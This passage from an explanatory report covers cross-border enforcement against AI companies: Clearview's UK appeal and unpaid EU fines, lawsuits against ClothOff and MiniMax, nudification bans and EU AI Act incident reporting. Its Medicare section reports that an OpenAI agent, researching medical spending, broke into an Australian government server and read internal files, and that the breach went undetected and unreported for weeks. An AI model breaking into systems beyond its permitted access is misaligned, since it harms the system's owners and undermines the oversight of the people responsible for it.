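The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the result. Clearview had relied on comity, the respect that states owe to each other's official acts. It argued that its work was so closely tied to its customers' policing and security work that regulating it would interfere with the core functions of foreign states. According to the summary in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only activities over which EU member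 states kept control when they gave powers to the Union. Having foreign police as customers does not bring a private company within it.

The Upper Tribunal also took a broad view of monitoring. It held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data about people can be enough, even if no one is watching them, if someone might later use the data to profile them. For example, if a police officer in another country uploads a photo and Clearview returns pictures of a woman in Leeds, Clearview could be monitoring her even if no one at the company was watching her. The law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers, even if the company does no monitoring itself.

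Clearview's comity argument has some force, since a British order to delete faces could make a tool used by foreign police less useful. But the ICO directed its order at a supplier and did not tell any police force how to investigate crime. If Clearview were right, a company could collect data about the whole British population and avoid British privacy law by selling only to foreign governments.

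The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says that a deletion order could end its business. Privacy International, which joined the case on the ICO's side, told the court that the comity argument matters only if Clearview first wins on whether its technology monitors behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Clearview does not claim that its own monitoring, as opposed to its customers', would be exempt.

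If the Upper Tribunal's ruling stands, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. Even a complete victory would only confirm the ICO's power to make the decision. Like the Garante, the ICO would still need US help to collect the money from New York.

### Why American courts do not collect European fines

In 1825, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the court defined penal laws as those that punish rather than compensate. Clearview's fines count as punishment because the money would go to a state and not to the people in the photographs. New York's statute on recognising foreign money judgments also excludes taxes, fines and other penalties.

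One reason for the rule is that enforcement is territorial. A fine is a state's own claim, so collecting Italy's fine in New York would extend Italian public power there. Judges also do not want to choose between foreign governments' policies. A court that collected a privacy fine for Italy might next have to consider a fine that an autocratic government had imposed on an American newspaper for criticising its president. Refusing both avoids that choice, but it also gives Clearview the same protection as the newspaper.

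EU countries have agreed to collect many of each other's fines, but Scorza complained that he had no such convention to use against Clearview. He was working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to formally notify the company of the Italian decision, three years after the Garante had made it, and hoped that an American judge could then order Clearview to cooperate. That seems optimistic, because although formal notice would answer an objection that Clearview had never properly received the decision, the fine would still be a foreign one.

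### Directors, customers and prosecutors

France's second penalty added to a debt it already could not collect. The Dutch regulator threatened Clearview with further penalties of up to €5.1 million if it disobeyed the regulator's orders, but also considered acting against the company's directors. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* reports that the regulator might penalise them personally. According to Computable, this was a possible next step if the company's fines proved uncollectable, and the people at risk included Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive. A fine on a director living in New York is subject to the same rule as a fine on the company. But directors may want to visit Europe or own property there, so a personal penalty could cause them trouble even if no American court helped to collect it.

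The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had more direct power over Clearview's possible customers. It warned Dutch organisations that using the service was illegal, and it can punish a Dutch police force or company without anyone's help. In its annual report for 2024, it said it had published the decision partly to give this warning. It also expected European firms to become more careful about building similar products. Deterring Dutch customers limits one kind of harm, since fewer people in the Netherlands will search the database, but it does not remove Dutch faces from it or stop police elsewhere from searching for them.

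On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers under a provision that makes some GDPR violations crimes. noyb says a successful case could send executives to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe, and would let prosecutors use EU-wide criminal procedures. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to take up the complaint, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A conviction would put more pressure on the managers than another unpaid fine, but the complaint comes from a campaign group, and prosecutors would have to prove that individuals committed a crime as well as that the company broke the rules.

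Clearview does have to answer to American courts. SecurityWeek reported that by 2023 it could no longer sell its main database to private clients in the United States. It has also tried to settle claims from Americans who say it misused their photos, but in July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement because nobody representing the nationwide group of claimants had agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. American regulators and claimants therefore have much more leverage over Clearview than Europeans do. It is less clear whether the federal government wants to help Europe, since Clearview has been seeking more federal contracts.

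### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI has been far more willing than Clearview to answer a foreign government, but it was slow to tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November 2026.

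The break-in happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time (18 June in California). OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got into the server and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent only internally, in training, without the safeguards it puts on its public models.

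OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs that followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September at 2.42 a.m. Australian time. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or passwords.

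The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in their website on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian reporting. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach.

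*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it. Of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, about 54 passed before OpenAI had documented what happened and about 29 passed afterwards.

The first delay lasted eight weeks because OpenAI had not detected the breach. It was running the agent itself and had records of what the agent did, which is the best position a provider can be in to detect a breach, but it seems to have found this one only because a different incident led it to search those records. A reporting duty that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened this delay.

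OpenAI could have avoided the second delay. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told Australians that it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The model had found a weakness that anyone else could have used, and Services Australia could not start repairing the site until it knew. Although a company may reasonably want to check its facts before reporting that its own model hacked a government, OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

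### What Australian law required

OpenAI probably had no duty under Australian law to report the incident. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law. Its notifiable data breaches scheme was written for organisations that lose control of their own data, and it requires them to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. The data in this case belonged to Services Australia, and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had reached any personal information. Hacking into a government computer may be a crime, but a ban on hacking does not by itself require the hacker to report it.

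A clear duty to report might not have produced a quick report either. Services Australia is a government agency with a legal duty to report, and it is within Australian regulators' reach. An official audit found that it reported 165 of its own data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of those cases, or 71%, it reported at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took about 29 days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because working out whose personal data has leaked can take longer than confirming a break-in, but they make it hard to blame late reporting mainly on distance.

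In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a post dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon accepted that the company should have alerted the government earlier and promised to report future incidents immediately (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*), but the promise has no legal force.

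Australia has set up a taskforce and asked government agencies for a rapid review. It also plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. To cover a case like this one, the law would have to require the developer whose system caused the break-in to report it, even when the known harm is small.

### Why reach did not bring an early warning

Clearview shows that a provider can be out of Europe's reach without being Chinese. It has been less responsive than DeepSeek on privacy. It also had less reason to cooperate, because its customers were governments outside the EU and its product did not depend on European users or app stores.

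Australia was in a much better position with OpenAI. American courts would probably refuse to collect an Australian fine too, but OpenAI has users in Australia and an interest in the government's goodwill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that AI companies also see Australia as a promising place for data centres. Once the breach was public, OpenAI apologised and sent an executive to answer questions within two weeks. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government since then.

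Australia could not use that leverage before 10 September because the government did not know about the incident. A regulator can demand documents about an incident it knows of, but it first relies on the provider to disclose it or the victim to notice it. Services Australia had not noticed an intruder on its own server for almost three months.

OpenAI may have reported the break-in partly because it does business in Australia. A company with no business there might have found the break-in in August and not reported it, although one case is not enough to be sure. But OpenAI's notice was still late, so being within a regulator's reach does not ensure timely reporting. The provider also has to look for incidents in its own records and tell the authorities before it has finished investigating, and the authorities have to read the email.

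## Lawsuits against ClothOff and MiniMax

A victim who wins damages has a better chance of collecting them abroad than European regulators have of collecting their fines from Clearview. But before the victim's lawyers can look for assets, they must find the defendant, deliver the court papers, show that the court has jurisdiction and obtain a judgment.

In autumn 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the alleged operators of ClothOff, a service that turns ordinary photos into fake nudes, in a US court. The teenager's lawyers have struggled to find the defendants. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, over its video generator that same autumn. MiniMax, by contrast, hired American lawyers and is defending itself in a California federal court.

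### Finding the people behind ClothOff

In 2023, a classmate used ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of the girl at the beach into a nude image. Her classmates made similar images of other girls and shared them on Snapchat, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5.

Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that at first she only wanted to know what had happened and which images the classmate had used. So she began by suing the classmate. Because her claims relied partly on federal child pornography laws, people who knew the facts invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Vogt found it "extremely difficult" to get information out of anybody.

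In October 2025 she sued the service itself, with help from a legal clinic at Yale. Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025) summarises her central claim, that the defendants offer to undress nearly anyone without the safeguards needed to prevent child sexual abuse material. She names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the siblings Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva in Minsk, Belarus. The Guardian had linked the siblings to ClothOff in a 2024 investigation. It had also traced some payments for the service to Texture Oasis, a London company that claimed to sell products for architects.

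The teenager wants the court to take the whole site offline and have its images deleted. ClothOff told Fox News that using the service to make sexual images of children was "technically impossible", and compared the criticism to early reactions to Photoshop. The lawsuit alleges that the service can make such images, and that people used it in 2023 to make them of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17.

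Some victims cannot name a company to sue. In June 2026, families sued a Pennsylvania private school and several AI companies over hundreds of fake images of at least 59 girls, but Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that the AI companies were still unnamed. Others have sued larger firms that are easier to find. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes a case against SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Stability AI, whose image models are available for download. The plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make explicit images of them as children. Plaintiffs who sue a large developer still have to prove that it is responsible for what someone else did with its model.

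### Serving papers in China

*Disney v. Minimax* (2025), the studios' complaint of 16 September 2025, names MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) and Nanonoble, a Singapore company that is listed as the developer of the Hailuo AI app in Apple's store and receives the app's subscription payments. The studios had identified the companies to sue, but they still had to serve them with the complaint.

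China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on delivering court papers abroad. An American plaintiff who wants to serve a company in Shanghai has the papers translated into Chinese and sends them to China's Ministry of Justice. The ministry checks the request and passes it to the Chinese courts. A local court delivers the papers, and proof of delivery returns through the same offices. China has objected to service by post, so the plaintiff can't mail the complaint. The process is slow because several offices handle each request in turn, and neither the plaintiff nor the American judge can hurry them. Levy (2025) reports in *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* that specialists told the studios to expect service to take eight to 24 months.

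On 19 December 2025 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld threatened to dismiss the studios' case because more than 90 days had passed without proof of service. The studios replied that the 90-day limit does not apply to defendants abroad, and he let the case continue.

MiniMax's side eventually agreed to bypass the treaty. *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026), a post on the AI and copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the defendants' American law firm proposed to accept the complaint on their behalf, and that in return they got until 24 April to respond. The two sides agreed to this by early March, less than six months after the lawsuit began, whereas the specialists had expected service to take at least eight months. The post also describes cases against two other Chinese companies. Musicians suing Kunlun had not managed to serve it,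 while the plaintiffs suing ByteDance delivered their papers to its office in Sacramento.

### Email and defendants without an address

Service by email would be much quicker, but American courts disagree about when a plaintiff may use it. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (2025) summarises a leading case, in which the owner of the "Baby Shark" song sued dozens of Chinese businesses over counterfeit merchandise. According to The Fashion Law's *A U.S. Court Just Made It Harder to Sue China-Based Counterfeiters*, the trial judge first allowed service by email, but two sellers appeared and objected. He then held that it violated the Hague Convention and dismissed the claims against them. He also refused a default judgment against sellers who had not appeared. An appeals court upheld his approach in December 2025.

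The treaty does not apply if the plaintiff does not know the defendant's address. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports a case in which a judge held that Chinese sellers on Amazon and other sites could be served by email because they had given no names or addresses. *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight* (Brush, 2026) reports that, despite the Baby Shark ruling, a Manhattan judge accepted Google's electronic service on an alleged phishing group in China.

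Under these rules, a company with a known headquarters in Shanghai can insist on the slow official route, while one that hides its address may receive the papers by email within minutes. The plaintiff must still look for the address first. In guidance for mass lawsuits against online sellers, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, where the ClothOff case is pending, asks plaintiffs what they did to find each defendant and serve it in the usual way. The same court once refused email service on a defendant for lack of facts, then allowed it after the plaintiff showed that it could not confirm the defendant's address in China, according to Kalish and Madara's *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant*.

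The rules give the teenager's lawyers several ways to serve the defendants. A British Virgin Islands company must have a registered agent on the islands, who can receive papers for it. Belarus belongs to the Hague Convention, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington held in *Amazon.com Inc. v. Parkhomenko* (2024) that the treaty does not forbid serving people there by email. Even so, Vogt's colleague John Langford was still trying to serve the defendants when TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* covered the case in early 2026. The defendants had not appeared, and the court had not ruled on the teenager's claims.

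### Establishing jurisdiction over MiniMax

A defendant that has been served can still contest the court's jurisdiction over it. MiniMax and SXJT asked the judge to dismiss the case on that ground. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), they argued that "MiniMax" is only a brand name, that SXJT had not directed any activity at the United States, and that any American business belonged to Nanonoble.

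Judge Blumenfeld rejected this on 22 May 2026. No single US state had general power over the defendants, so a federal rule let him consider their links with the country as a whole. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that he relied on an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark, which SXJT filed, according to the complaint. A company that seeks American protection for its brand can hardly claim to have no interest in the American market. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) notes that the evidence on jurisdiction conflicted. The judge had to decide only whether the studios had shown enough to proceed, so SXJT may be able to contest jurisdiction again.

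ClothOff's operators could make a similar objection if they ever appeared in court. The teenager's complaint includes a November 2023 TikTok advertisement for the service, and her lawyers could use such advertising to argue that ClothOff sought American customers.

The ruling in the MiniMax case also let the copyright claims proceed. The studios say MiniMax copied their films to train its model, and that Hailuo produces close likenesses of Darth Vader, the Minions and other characters on request. Nanonoble replied that the training happened in China, outside the reach of American copyright law, and that the studios could not infringe their own copyright by generating 52 test videos. The judge found the claims plausible, partly because MiniMax had used the characters to advertise Hailuo.

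In June, Nanonoble filed counterclaims arguing that the studios' investigators had accepted Hailuo's terms of use when they signed in to test the model. Those terms forbid infringing outputs and make users cover any resulting liability, so the studios could have to pay their own damages. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use in Disney’s Answer* (2026) calls this creative lawyering and reports that the studios deny the terms are enforceable. The dispute matters beyond copyright because outsiders usually investigate a hosted model by prompting it. If Nanonoble won, a provider could use its terms to make investigating its model expensive.

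As of June 2026, the court had neither ruled on infringement nor ordered MiniMax to change Hailuo. The studios say a fix would be easy because Hailuo already filters violence and nudity.

### What a default judgment would be worth

If ClothOff's operators receive the papers and do not respond, the teenager can ask for a default judgment. The judge would treat the facts in her complaint as true but still check that they support a legal claim. Winston & Strawn describes a Florida patent case in which a Hong Kong company did not file a defence, yet the judge dismissed the claim after three years. The complaint named a product line without identifying a model or showing how it matched the patent.

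The teenager has a clearer injury, and federal law lets victims of certain child sexual exploitation crimes claim $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss. Collecting the money would be much harder. The United States has no treaty with Belarus on enforcing civil judgments. Under English common-law rules, courts in the British Virgin Islands generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. A company that ignored a New Jersey lawsuit would probably not meet either condition.

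An injunction would be more useful to her. A federal injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps the defendant disobey it. Her lawyers could take it to American web hosts, domain registries and payment firms. These companies would have much more reason to act than Apple and Google had when Berlin's privacy regulator sent them its notices about DeepSeek. But the injunction could not retrieve images that classmates had already saved, and a foreign host could ignore it.

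MiniMax could also have chosen not to appear in court, and the studios would then have had a larger judgment to collect. They could claim up to $150,000 for each work that MiniMax deliberately infringed, or about $75 million for the roughly 500 registered works listed in the complaint. They could have pursued American subscription revenue passing through app stores and payment firms, or asked for an order to keep Hailuo off the American market.

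A default judgment would have been hard to enforce in China. Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and the United States and China have no such treaty. Chinese courts read reciprocity narrowly for years, but in 2017 a court in Wuhan recognised a California judgment, citing an American court's earlier enforcement of a Chinese one. Other Chinese courts have since recognised American judgments, and the Supreme People's Court loosened the test further in 2022. But the 2022 guidance excludes intellectual property cases because copyright and similar rights are territorial, so the studios could not count on it.

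Chinese courts also refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the defendant did not receive proper notice, the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, or enforcement would violate China's sovereignty or public interest. A plaintiff who serves the defendant by email to save a year may therefore lose the chance to collect in China. The Chinese court may cut an award that far exceeds the plaintiff's actual loss, and the studios would find it difficult to prove that each infringed work had cost them $150,000.

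### Whether the Hong Kong listing helps

MiniMax's parent company, MiniMax Group, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO* puts the gross proceeds at about HK$4.8 billion (US$615 million). The group could therefore afford even the maximum award, but the money is not necessarily in Hong Kong, and the studios could not seize the shares because they belong to investors. The complaint also doesn't name the parent, and a judgment against a subsidiary does not normally bind its parent.

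Courts in Hong Kong and Singapore apply much the same common-law rule as those in the British Virgin Islands. By defending the case, MiniMax's side may have made a judgment easier to enforce in both places. Under Hong Kong law, a defendant who appears in a foreign court only to dispute its jurisdiction has not submitted to it, but Nanonoble also filed counterclaims. It would struggle to persuade a Singapore judge that it never accepted the California court's authority. SXJT would be in a similar position if it defends the claims against it. Courts in either city might still refuse to enforce any part of an award they considered punitive.

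MiniMax may have given up the protection of staying away partly because of its Hong Kong listing. It had to tell investors about the lawsuit, and it denied the allegations in its listing document, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). An unanswered $75 million claim would worry a public company's shareholders. MiniMax's lawyers agreed to accept the complaint about two months after the listing, but the timing alone does not show that the listing caused this. MiniMax also has a large foreign business to protect. It says its products had served over 200 million people in more than 200 countries and regions by September 2025. The risk of losing its American business seems at least as good an explanation as the listing. ClothOff's operators, who already hide from the public, have much less reason to protect a reputation.

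### Hosts, advertisers and payment firms

Public authorities and technology companies have tried to stop nudification services without waiting for individual victims to win in court. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites. San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint* (2024) counts 200 million visits to them in six months. The city could act for the public, so it did not need a victim to come forward. In June 2025 it announced a settlement in which Briver LLC, one of the operators, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. It also announced that ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, though a site that only blocks Californians can still harm people elsewhere.

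In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI nudification apps. The suit sought to stop the company advertising on Meta's platforms. Because Joy Timeline was registered in Hong Kong, Meta did not have to serve papers through another country or ask a foreign court to enforce the result. Meta was protecting its own service, and winning would remove CrushAI's advertisements without closing the apps.

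Hosts and payment firms could do more damage to a service, which cannot run without servers or earn much without a way to charge customers. Indicator examined 85 nudification sites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. ClothOff used a London company with an unrelated business, which suggests that its operators expected payment firms to refuse them if the firms knew what ClothOff was selling. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general sent letters asking search engines and payment firms to do more against fake sexual images. These were only requests, but the attorneys general can also investigate and sue.

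Governments can sometimes seize a site's web address without finding its owner. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department did this in June 2026. Seizure works when the company that manages the address is within reach of US authorities, but the owner can still move the site to another address.

### Whether the services come back

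ClothOff has survived removal from both major app stores and bans from platforms including X, Discord and YouTube. It still had over 3 million users in November 2024, according to New Jersey 101.5, and in early 2026 people could still reach it on the web and through a bot on the messaging service Telegram. Telegram can also be hard to bring to court. Australia's online safety regulator sued it in July 2026 over a separate matter and was still trying to serve the papers in mid-August, according to *Telegram lawsuit held up by Australian regulator's difficulties serving platform* (Sinha, 2026).

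CrushAI is the clearest example of a company coming back after being removed. Meta said it had repeatedly removed the company's advertisements, and that the company kept evading its review to place new ones. Changing the name on an advertisement is easy. ClothOff may also operate behind other brands. The New Jersey complaint alleges that several nudification sites send their images to ClothOff's system for processing. If so, closing one of those sites would achieve little, because another could connect to the same system within days. Closing ClothOff's own system would disrupt all of them at once. Vogt's team could test the allegation if the case reached the stage where each side must hand over evidence, but they would get none from a defendant that never appeared in court.

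Some closures last. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sharing fake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Its operators wrote that they had lost data and would not relaunch. The site depended on a large archive and community that were difficult to rebuild. A nudification service is probably easier to replace because it mainly needs a way to attract customers and an image model, and anyone can download some of these models. These are individual cases and do not show how often closed services return.

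### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying"). The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so ClothOff's operators cannot avoid it by being in Minsk. Violating the Act's prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As with Clearview, a European regulator would have little chance of collecting such a fine from a company with no European assets.

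In practice, the ban will have most force against companies that have something to lose in Europe, such as operators registered in the EU and large providers whose general image tools people can use to undress someone. These companies have to obey such a law or challenge it, while an anonymous operator can ignore it. When Minnesota passed its own ban, Elon Musk's xAI sued, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over law banning nudify apps* (2026). In September a judge rejected xAI's argument that it needed urgent protection, noting that it had waited almost three months to sue. A critical account of the ruling on the blog Techdirt argues that the Minnesota law is too broad. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and it does not require that the person in the image refused consent.

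The EU ban may have more effect through intermediaries. Berlin's notices about DeepSeek put little legal pressure on the app stores because the alleged illegality was hard to judge. It is much easier to judge an app that advertises that it can "undress anyone", so an app store or web host that leaves one up after a notice takes a greater legal risk. The AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so the Act does not directly reach a teenager who uses such an app on a classmate, and national criminal law has to deal with that case.

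## Incident reporting by foreign developers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans nudification apps, and it also regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The duty applies equally to developers in Hangzhou, San Francisco and Paris, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that ignore it.

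### Which foreign developers the Act covers

Article 2 applies the Act to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider need not be established in the EU, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

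DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator in 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market. That defence would be weaker under the AI Act, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines counts downloads, cloud services and access through other firms' apps as ways of placing a model on the market. A lab that uploads its weights to a public site accessible from Europe has probably placed its model on the EU market, even without opening an office or making a sale. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

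If another firm builds a developer's model into a product for the EU market, the developer keeps its duties under the Act unless it has explicitly ruled out distribution there, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea in licences for its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European firm that builds such a model into its product anyway takes on the model provider's duties. The Commission can reach that firm easily, but the firm did not train the model and may be unable to explain its faults.

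The Act also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance models that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1.

### Representatives and the exemption for open models

Before placing a model on the EU market, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, as the online guide *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains.

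If the representative resigns as required, the AI Office could get an early warning, but it would also lose its contact in the EU just when it needs one. Having a representative also does not give the EU a way to collect fines, because the Act imposes fines for general-purpose models on the provider. DeepSeek's GDPR representative in Vienna does not automatically fill this role, because the AI Act requires a separate written mandate.

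Many open-weight developers do not need a representative. Under *Article 53* and the article on representatives, a provider is exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The Commission's FAQ adds that the provider must not charge for the model. An exempt provider also does not have to prepare technical documents for authorities or for firms building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

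These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the general-purpose rules, a foreign lab has to report serious incidents to the Commission only if its model is in this category.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Engineers often estimate this number as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, or fragment of a word, times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, the basis of R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption probably didn't cover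 the model behind the chatbot that alarmed privacy regulators in 2025.

The Act does not set the threshold by parameter count alone, although the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), equates it with roughly 70 billion parameters. By the same estimate, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.26 × 10^25, which is above it.

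The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model passes the threshold, or will pass it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue in the notification that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. This process is weaker for a distant lab because it relies on the lab to notify. The Commission can estimate the training computation if the lab has published the size of its training data, but it cannot calculate it from the weights alone.

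### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

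A break-in that an AI agent carries out without damaging anything may not qualify as a reportable incident. Researchers have begun to test how well such thresholds identify real incidents.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must include possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, also report to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

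The Act sets no deadline in days for incident reports on models. Specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools and medical devices.

| Harm | Code of Practice: models with systemic risk | Article 73: high-risk systems |
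|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

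OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in roughly 29 days after documenting it. Under the Code, a serious breach of that kind would call for a report within five days. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, not to the agency with the vulnerable server, because the reporting duty does not include warning the victim.

### Why Article 73 does not yet help

Article 73 covers incident reports on finished systems with a particular use, while Article 55 covers reports on the general-purpose models inside them. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems report to a national market surveillance authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The European Commission's draft guidance on these reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), treats the two duties separately and does not cover reports on models.

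In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Article 73 depends on those rules, so authorities will probably receive few or no reports under it before they apply. Until then, the AI Act's main source of incident reports is the model's provider, who may be on another continent and may not know about the deployer.

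National authorities are also behind schedule. According to 高, only eight EU countries had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025.

### What the Commission can do

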